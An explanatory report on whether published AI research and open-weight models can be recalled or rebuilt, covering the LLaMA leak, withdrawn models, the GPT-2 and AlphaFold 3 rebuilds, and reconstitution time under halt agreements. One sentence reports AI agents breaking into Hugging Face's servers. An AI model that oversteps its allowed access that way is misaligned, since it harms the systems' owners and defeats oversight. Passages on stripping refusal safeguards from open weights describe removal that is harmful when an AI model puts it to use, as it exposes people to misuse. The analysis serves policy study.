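# The irreversible spread of published AI research and open-weight models

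## What is public, what rebuilding takes, and the argument in question

Artificial intelligence researchers publish much of their work, including papers describing their methods, the code that implements them, training data and, in many cases, the finished models. Anyone can copy this material, and the copies stay in circulation even if the publisher later withdraws the original. This complicates proposals to stop or slow work at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time). A state or company may practice restraint, meaning that it declines to build, publish or release something it could, but other people already have much of the know-how. Some critics conclude that restraint is pointless. Whether they are right depends on what exactly is public and what else rebuilding would require. Eight cases between 2019 and November 2026 provide evidence on both questions.

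### Papers, code, weights and data

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is how developers find those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then makes the raw model useful for particular purposes, with less computing and a lot of human labour. Inference means running the trained model, as happens each time someone types a question into a chatbot.

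A research paper usually describes the architecture (the arrangement of computations that uses the weights), the training method and the test results. Just learning which approach worked saves a competent team considerable time. The paper seldom contains enough detail to repeat the work exactly. Developers tend not to publish their settings, data preparation and failed attempts in detail, and outsiders know little about how they build most of their advanced models.

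A code repository fills part of that gap. It may contain inference code, which runs an existing model, training code, which produces one, or both. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with inference code but not training code. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that even training code may depend on software libraries that only one organisation has, and that it will hardly run without them.

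Weights are the result of training, so whoever has the file skips the most expensive part. The weights alone are not quite enough to run a model, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Such a release leaves out how to make another model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares it to a finished artifact without the blueprint, because researchers often lack the training data, the developer's decisions about how to select it, the procedures for training on human feedback, and the hardware configuration.

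Datasets are easy to store. The Pile, a public text collection used in training Meta's first LLaMA model, takes up 1,346 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But a dataset is only raw material, and building a model from it also takes a method and computing power. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their datasets private, since the copyright status of much training text is unclear.

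This is why "open-weight" and "open-source" are different terms. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild and change it, under a licence that imposes few conditions. Most AI models called open-source come without the training data or the training code, and some carry restrictive licences. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without them. A few projects do release the whole pipeline. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 as an example, and also describes a dispute over what counts as open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the data. The weights matter most for recall and reuse, so an open-weight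 model here means one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever else its developer has published. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

### How much computing, and how fast the bill falls

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

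Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia processor. Data that Epoch AI released in January 2026 put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If one H100 in a large cluster sustains something like 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run the size of Grok 4's would keep 100,000 of them busy for about five months.

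Building on a model that somebody else has trained is cheaper than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it takes little compute compared with pre-training. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, and it works even on closed models, because the student needs only the teacher's answers.

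Training a model from scratch to a given level of capability also takes less compute over time, a trend called algorithmic progress. Nobody knows its speed precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt AI development, uses the low figure. After three years at threefold a year, matching Grok 4 would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly two months on 10,000 H100s. At sixtyfold a year, it would take roughly two months on a single H100, if one chip had enough memory.

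Both extrapolations assume that progress depends only on the passage of time, and it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from the growth of training runs, because some innovations help mainly at large scale. If so, a cap on the size of runs would slow algorithmic progress too, and a group with a small cluster would gain less from the published improvements than the headline rates suggest.

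### Why parties to an agreement care about rebuilding time

If two rival powers agree to halt frontier development, each will ask how soon the other could secretly resume and catch up or get ahead. Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that an agreement has halted or removed, and a party's reconstitution capacity is the knowledge, weights, data, chips and people it has for doing so. A party that discovers cheating can restart its own programme in time if reconstitution takes years. But if it takes weeks, each side has reason to fear being second, which gives it a reason to cheat first.

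*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a formal game. In its illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 when both pause, 3.2 when only it advances, 1.0 when both race, and 0.6 when only its rival advances. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

The time available for a response depends on how the follower makes progress. Gan gives it two sources: its own research, at a speed *a*, and diffusion of what the leader already knows, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

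T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The logarithm appears because diffusion slows as the follower catches up and has less left to copy, until the follower advances only through its own research. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to draw level. In the simplest version of the model, those numbers imply that about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt comes from diffusion. That share is an inference from the model and has not been measured.

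Gan assumes that both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a cheating follower can do more research each month, and its catch-up time shrinks from twelve months to 8.6 after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. In the worked example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, in month 19. The inputs come from a scenario, and Gan says there is no evidence to fix some of the payoffs, so the dates deserve little confidence. The mechanism is more useful, and anything that speeds up a rival's rebuilding, including published research, would also shorten catch-up time.

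Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, raises a similar concern when considering how much notice a state should have to give before withdrawing from a treaty. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind, but obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building data centres. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12, so Finke recommends 4 months' notice. The scenario assumes the necessary knowledge is available, so the chips alone put the country on roughly equal footing with the leaders.

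### The argument in five steps

That assumption has a history. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, argued that small models, open weights and cheaper training would put dangerous capabilities within reach of people whom controls on large computing clusters do not catch. Kembery wanted different controls, on algorithms and access for example. The argument against restraint starts from similar observations and goes further:

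1. Nobody can recall what is already public. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A host can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but not people who have stored or reposted the file. The leak of Meta's LLaMA and the later withdrawal of other models test this step.
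2. What is public suffices to rebuild an advanced model, or spares anyone the rebuilding. GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, two models that their developers withheld and others rebuilt from the papers, bear on the first half, as does DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer made its training method public. Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone may download, bears on the second.
3. The other inputs, chips above all, are within wide reach. The US computing rule of November 2026 is the test here.
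4. So reconstitution capacity is nearly universal. The draft halt treaty has to cope with exactly this possibility.
5. So restraint by the leading states gains them nothing. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic withheld from general release, offers a measure of the time that withholding buys. The US and Chinese export rules, which exempt past releases and control future ones, raise the same question for governments.

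Step 4 needs both steps 2 and 3, since a complete recipe is no use to someone without the chips to carry it out. Step 5 needs more than step 4, because it is about time as well as access. It depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's model or an open-weight one. Finke puts the United States about 7 months ahead of China. A lag of that length might help the leader a lot or very little, depending on what the leader does with the time.

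Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how to state step 5 exactly, at least for the decision to keep a finished model private. Withholding delays only those who have no other route to something comparable, such as theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, independent development or a foreign release. If an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which leaves a 39% chance that such an adversary still has no substitute after one year. Step 5 amounts to the claim that this chance is close to zero for everyone who matters. Under the same baseline, under-resourced defenders find substitutes more slowly than the adversaries do, so withholding can delay defenders longer than adversaries.

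### Running, retraining, advancing

"Rebuilding AI" can mean at least three things, and the argument tends to slide between them.

Running a released model takes the fewest resources. Solaiman and colleagues worked out what this took in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, needed at least eight H100 chips in a compressed form, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed $256,000 worth of chips, and small distilled models ran on a personal computer. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights at once takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, compared with 0.4 to run the compressed version. A small company can afford a single working installation, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies in parallel takes far more.

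The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly a thousand times the cost of running one. But a rebuilder only needs a model that performs as well as the original, not an exact copy of its weights, and published methods, algorithmic progress and distillation from an open-weight model all lower the cost.

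Advancing beyond the best existing model is harder still, because there is nothing to copy. Distillation cannot do it directly, since it needs a teacher model that is already better. Which capacity matters depends on what the parties to a halt fear. If they fear what an already released model can do, such as finding flaws in other people's software, a rival need only run it. If they fear systems stronger than any yet built, a rival has to get past the frontier, which a follower struggles to do in Gan's simulation. A follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the halted leader, but from then on it has only its own research, which moves at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the simulation's final milestone first, in month 39.6.

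## The LLaMA leak and withdrawn models: can a release be recalled?

The first step of the argument is that nobody can recall what is already public. Several companies have tried, and the best-documented attempt involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had offered only to approved applicants.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in *Introducing LLaMA* on 24 February 2023. The models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, and Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's far larger 2020 model, on most benchmarks. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta sent successful applicants a download link. Meta decided case by case and ruled out commercial use, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

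Within days someone, apparently one of those applicants, posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people fetch pieces of a file from one another without a central server. Much of what is known about the next few hours comes from an interview that shawwn (2023), an independent researcher, gave on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so shawwn looked through the partial files and found that the leaker had left in the original link to Meta's own server, which still worked. Meta shut the link off within two hours of shawwn telling everyone about it. Ninety minutes later, a full copy was online at Cloudflare's storage service, which charges nothing for outgoing traffic. shawwn guessed that thousands of people downloaded it.

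Meta did not deny the leak and told Vice that it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. It also began asking hosting sites to remove copies, and at least one user's repository went offline.

Meanwhile, other people were getting the models to run on cheap hardware. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, recorded this almost as it happened. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. Its compressed weights took up 4 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model and just under 8 for the 13-billion one. Willison had the smaller model working on a laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. By 12 March another user had the smaller model running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token (a word or part of a word). On 13 March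 a phone produced one token every 26 seconds. A day later an older phone was producing one per second, according to an update to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

LLaMA continued a text but did not reliably follow instructions. In the interview of 6 March, shawwn guessed that a clever research group would need a year or so to turn it into something like ChatGPT. A Stanford team published a rough version one week later. To make *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), the team had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five team members preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's model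 89 times. The team warned that this test was limited and that Alpaca made things up more often than OpenAI's model. The total of less than $600 excludes LLaMA's pre-training, which Meta had paid for. On 14 March, a public project called *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) did the fine-tuning in five hours on a single gaming graphics card.

Meta sent a formal copyright complaint to GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 20 March. The complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), named one repository, which held shawwn's download script, and GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories that included it and its copies. But the script only fetched files stored elsewhere, so its removal left the torrent and every downloaded copy intact. *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), a reply dated 31 March, denied that the material infringed any copyright. According to GitHub's *Guide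 to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues.

The leak saved outsiders a lot of work. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models, had needed several months just to organise its training data, according to shawwn, who helped start it. But the leak did not give outsiders a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, and the models people now had on their laptops were roughly comparable to one from 2020.

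### Two withdrawals and a ban

Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, whereas Microsoft chose to publish WizardLM-2 and then withdrew it within hours. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released the model on 15 April 2024, and the WizardLM team claimed that in its own tests the largest version came very close to a recent version of GPT-4. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relayed a report in The Information that Microsoft's rules required approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before any such release. Android Authority reported that the team deleted the model and apologised on 16 April because it had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing.

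By then several people had downloaded the weights and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a cloud company that was already offering WizardLM-2, continued to do so and had a partner firm run the missing toxicity test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, better than the 89.46 scored by the model Microsoft's team had built it from. OctoAI had an interest in a good result, but if the figures are right, the deleted model was less toxic than the original, which stayed online.

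More than two years later, WizardLM-2 is still easy to find. The Hugging Face user alpindale uploaded a copy, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, that had 9,808 downloads in one month in mid-2026. OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many models, listed it in June 2026 under Microsoft's name at $0.62 per million tokens on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft would have trouble objecting because it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone redistribute the files, and the owner cannot revoke it for people who keep to its terms.

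The second withdrawn model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was much older. The New York company Runway created the 2022 image generator with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Stability AI once asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then dropped the request, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, the image index used to train such models, contained links to sexual abuse images of children. It also identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images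 removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Copies stayed on the same site. In August 2026, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the user flishh, offered a mirror there with the original documentation and a note that Runway was not involved. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by another user, ZXC172, pointed to an archive with an exact copy of Runway's file.

Civitai, a hosting site that specialises in image models, announced in May 2025 that it would remove models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short grace period. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

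Many people wanted each of these models. A release with only a handful of downloads might well vanish when its developer deletes it, and nobody would write about it, so these cases do not prove that every publication is permanent. They suggest that a model with an audience, which frontier models always have, can no longer be recalled after a few hours online.

### How copies persist

A copy of a weights file works exactly as well as the original. Users can check that a copy is identical by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that in practice change if even one bit does. If the copy's hash matches that of Runway's file, it doesn't matter who hosts the copy.

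A torrent has no single point at which a developer or a court could intervene. Anyone who finishes the download can serve it to others, and the file stays available as long as one complete set of pieces is online. Ordinary mirrors are easier to shut down, but as shawwn found, one person can put up a new one in 90 minutes.

Compression multiplies the versions in circulation. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The compressed file has a different hash, so a host that searched only for the original's hash would miss it. A compressed WizardLM-2 is available from another host, where emsi's *WizardLM 2* describes it as the original version of 15 April 2024.

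Derived models also spread the original. When someone fine-tunes a model and publishes the result in full, the new file consists of the old weights with adjustments. WizardLM-2, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Even if every file called Mixtral were deleted, WizardLM-2 would still contain most of what Mistral's training produced. Some derivatives depend on the original, though. *Alpaca-LoRA* published only a small set of additional weights, which are useless without LLaMA. Its code loaded LLaMA from a copy on Hugging Face, and merging the two sets of weights was still on the project's to-do list.

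### What the developer loses besides the file

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, correct faults and switch the model off, as Anthropic did with closed models in June 2026. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls over every copy outside its own service.

Stanford's Alpaca team offered a public demo with a content filter and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that let others recognise the model's output. The team acknowledged that people could bypass both once they had the weights or trained their own version. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team closed the demo on 21 March 2023, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, but kept the code public. People could therefore still build versions without the safeguards after the only version that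 had them was withdrawn.

LLaMA's licence terms still formally applied after the leak. Alpaca inherited the ban on commercial use, and the *Alpaca-LoRA* to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!" But people who had the leaked file could ignore the terms unless Meta found them.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor a model once people can run it on their own machines. In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Meta what it had done to track the distribution and use of LLaMA. They complained that anyone could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight", and argued that companies can update closed models in response to abuse more effectively than open ones. More recently, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation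 and can lack oversight* reported that Anthropic had found people using its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have seen those conversations if they had taken place on the users' own machines.

Correcting a release does not change old copies, for the same reason. After the Stanford report, LAION took its image index offline, and eight months later it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. This did not change models already trained on the old index. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said the next step was to withdraw those models.

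Safeguards inside the weights, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are copied with the file, but users can remove them. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from NPR, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 from which users had removed the refusals by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. By the beginning of October the CBS count was more than 8,000. These counts show that removal has become routine, but they are poor evidence of how many people use such models or for what, because they measure uploads, and many uploads may be variants of the same few originals.

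Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous an altered version could become. It concluded that the danger was not substantially greater than with existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. OpenAI at least tested at the right time, because a developer can no longer act on a bad result after release.

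Some users have good reasons to want models that their developers can't control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. CBS reports that the safeguards on advanced Claude models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

### What a ban can still reach

A government can still restrict the use of a published model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the United States could ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. Most users get their models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all four companies. Banned models would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would not use them. MacCarthy compares such a ban with laws on guns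 and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view that weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate users, while bad actors abroad would download them anyway. Both claims can be true, because Peng's is about who can still get the file and MacCarthy's is about how many people will use it. Both matter for an agreement, so it helps to distinguish between removing a model from circulation, which means it disappears from the places people normally look, and removing it from existence, which means nobody has a copy.

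The evidence on circulation is weaker than it looks, because none of these cases tested the legal prohibition MacCarthy proposes, which would cover all major hosts and cloud providers at once. Runway and Microsoft each deleted their own copy of a model, but other copies remained on the same site. Civitai enforced a ban only on its own site, and the models moved to a larger one. GitHub acted against 403 repositories because of one letter, which suggests that large American companies would comply quickly with a prohibition. The modest download figure for WizardLM-2 doesn't show whether deletion reduced its use, since a model from 2024 would have lost most of its users to newer ones anyway.

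LLaMA is some evidence that ordinary firms respond to legal risk. In March 2023, Willison expected that unless Meta relaxed the licence, the model would mostly show that such models could run at home, and people would build on something else. Meta then allowed commercial use of its successor, Llama 2, so nobody found out how long the restriction would have held.

The effect of a ban on hosts and cloud providers also depends on a model's size. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop, and a ban can't stop someone who already has a copy there from using it. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters and takes about 70 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, several times what a gaming card can hold. Most people who want to use a model that large have to rent the hardware or pay a service that does, and a government can put pressure on both kinds of provider. A ban would therefore probably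 restrict larger models more, and these also tend to be more capable. Compression and better small models make such a ban less effective over time. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is already working to keep it available in case the hosting platforms take down altered models.

A rival state can store the file and run it in its own data centres, where an American ban has no force. MacCarthy accepts that jurisdiction is the real gap and wants to close it through cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers. A ban by both governments could keep a model out of commercial services in both countries, but neither government could be sure that the other had deleted its last copy, because even the uncompressed WizardLM-2, at about 280 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive.

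## GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3: withheld models rebuilt from their papers

LLaMA and WizardLM-2 stayed in circulation because people had copies of the weights. A developer can prevent that by publishing a paper and keeping the weights private, but the protection depends on how hard the model is to rebuild from the paper. Outsiders have rebuilt at least two important models this way: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

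### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. On topics common in that text, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and some samples stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

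OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that withholding the full model would limit how many organisations did so at first, while the field discussed the implications. It called the decision an experiment. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it explained that releasing successively larger versions left time to study the risks and benefits of each one.

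OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It based the May decision partly on how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model, and judged that many groups could already train something as capable as the version it was releasing. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter version OpenAI was withholding. But nobody had yet released a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the public. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also explicitly adopted staged release.

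So for six months, several groups that could have published an equivalent model chose not to. This kind of restraint is fragile because any one group can end it.

### Two students rebuild it

That same August, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They estimated that training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research programme.

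They also had more to work with than OpenAI's paper. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, to match GPT-2's training objective, and kept most of Grover's settings. The tokenizer came from OpenAI's release of the small GPT-2 models.

The dataset took more guesswork. OpenAI had said it used web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three votes, but had given few details of how it cleaned the text. The students collected such links from a public archive of Reddit, extracted the text, and removed near-duplicates and short documents. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation, without success. Their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard test sets.

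Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that if two beginners could replicate it, many others could too. They also defended their release on safety grounds, saying that large language models were then the best tool for countering machine-written text.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little risk. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors can replicate language models without a release. Withholding the model had delayed a public equivalent by about six months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 does not seem to have been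 very dangerous.

### From $43,000 to about $40

People still rebuild GPT-2 as an exercise, so the cost of training it is unusually well documented. Much of the record comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and a founding member of OpenAI. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) estimates that the original training run, a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips, cost $43,000. In 2024 he reproduced the model in 24 hours for $672 with a program called llm.c, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

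Karpathy's next project, nanochat, lets anyone train a small chatbot from scratch on rented chips. When it appeared in October 2025, Willison noted that a 12-hour run slightly outperformed GPT-2. By late January 2026 Karpathy had cut the time to about three hours. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports the lowest time since then, 1.65 hours, which costs about $40 at Karpathy's rate of $24 an hour.

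| Date | Training run | Time and chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours, 32 TPU v3 | $43,000 |
| 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | cloud TPUs | about $50,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 24 hours, 8 H100s | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat at launch | 12 hours, 8 H100s | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours, 8 H100s | $73 |
| 2026 | nanochat, lowest time found | 1.65 hours, 8 H100s | about $40 |

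In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the MIT researcher Hans Gundlach estimates how much three factors contributed to the fall in cost from about $50,000 to $672. Chips became about ten times cheaper for the same amount of computing. The 2024 run needed about a third as many operations, mainly because of better data and better use of it. This leaves a factor of about 2.25 for software that made fuller use of the chips. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four, in which case the software's share could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

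The data factor has two parts. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, whereas OpenAI used a more mixed set. OpenAI also seems to have trained its model on the same text about ten times, which wastes computing. Gundlach therefore suspects that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply in 2019 by collecting more text and going through it once.

Training a model to match GPT-2 took 24 hours on eight H100s in 2024 and three hours on the same chips in 2026, while the hourly rent fell only from $28 to $24. Karpathy credits faster code, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), changes to the architecture, and the data. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 12 in the whole fall in cost from $43,000 to $73, and everything else for a factor of about 50. These factors are rough, partly because the 2024 and 2026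 runs used different tests of whether a model matched GPT-2.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a cleaner measurement because the chips and the data don't change. Contestants train a model on eight H100s until its prediction error on a fixed collection of text falls to 3.28, about the level of a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. The record table in *modded-nanogpt*, the competition's code repository, starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A June 2026 post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* announced a record of 77.34 seconds.

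That is a 35-fold improvement in two years, and Gundlach finds that nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations rather than running them faster. Some of the contestants are now AI agents, which had been credited with four recent contributions as of April 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what such agents can do.

This amounts to progress of almost sixfold a year over two years in which people competed on this exact task. Gundlach arrives at 1.6-fold a year by spreading a gain of about 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, reasoning that the competition started from a GPT-2-style recipe. Both figures are defensible, but Gundlach's describes how far the recipe has moved since 2019. Some of the tricks work only for this benchmark or this size of model. Karpathy found the same with nanochat and advises checking every setting at the size one intends to train.

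### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. The paper came with detailed pseudocode, which describes a program step by step but cannot be run. DeepMind did not release the code or the weights. Researchers could use the model through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial use.

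DeepMind withheld the code partly for commercial reasons, since Isomorphic wanted to use the model to develop drugs. Many scientists objected in an open letter to *Nature*, arguing that they could not properly check or build on the work. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November and made the weights available to academics on request.

By then, others had produced their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 at the end of August, less than four months after the paper, and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September. The company reported a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places small molecules in a protein, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

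A team at MIT released Boltz-1 and its training code on 17 November, under a licence that allows commercial use. The team reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. Boltz-1 took 68,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, while AlphaFold 3 took nearly 150,000 steps with 256. The team estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed about four times as much computing time. In January 2025, ByteDance published a technical report on its own reproduction, Protenix.

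The teams tested their own models, so a difference of one percentage point means little. Even so, at least four groups in two countries came close to the original within eight months, and one of them used about a quarter of the computing power.

Teams could rebuild AlphaFold 3 because much of the data and code behind it was already public. DeepMind trained it mainly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures that laboratories around the world have contributed since 1971. The rebuilders could download the same structures. DeepMind had also published the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and an academic project called OpenFold had then rebuilt its training process. The MIT team used structures predicted by OpenFold as additional training data.

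### How fast the computing requirement falls

GPT-2's price mixes cheaper chips with better methods. Estimates of algorithmic progress try to isolate the methods.

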